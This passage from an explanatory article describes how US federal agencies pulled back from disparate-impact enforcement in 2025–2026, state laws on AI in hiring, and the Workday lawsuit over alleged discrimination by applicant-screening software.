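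The federal government has largely stopped supporting this approach. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s hiring guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office believes the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests are job-related and require plaintiffs to propose a less harmful alternative that works equally well.

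On that view, a low impact ratio would be only a small part of a case. The plaintiff would also need evidence that the software itself caused the gap in selection rates and that a fairer version would select equally good workers. An auditor who has only the selection rates cannot provide either kind of evidence.

Other agencies have followed. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026 (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

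In December 2026 the EEOC voted to end a 60-year-old requirement for large companies to report the make-up of their workforce (Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*). New York City's rule defines its race and sex categories by reference to that federal report, so the city may need to write the categories into the rule itself.

The Civil Rights Act remains in force, and workers can still sue. Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel advise the government but don't bind the courts. Burrows (2026), who formerly chaired the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act still provides the right test for any screening software, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

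Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it in 2025.

### The Workday case

The most prominent American lawsuit over hiring software concerns Workday, whose products screen applicants for many large employers. Derek Mobley, a black job seeker, sued the company in 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

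Workday argued that it was not the employer, but the judge let the case continue on the theory that a vendor can be liable when it screens applicants for an employer. In May 2025, she also gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. In June 2026, she ruled that Workday must face claims under California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring*.

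These rulings decide who can sue and which claims can proceed. They do not decide whether the software discriminated, and they do not free employers from responsibility. Bana told Dunham that the legal risk still lies with the company doing the hiring, and New York's law makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for making sure an audit happens. Bana recommends that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the software and see how they do, which would provide the evidence on job performance that New York's audits lack.
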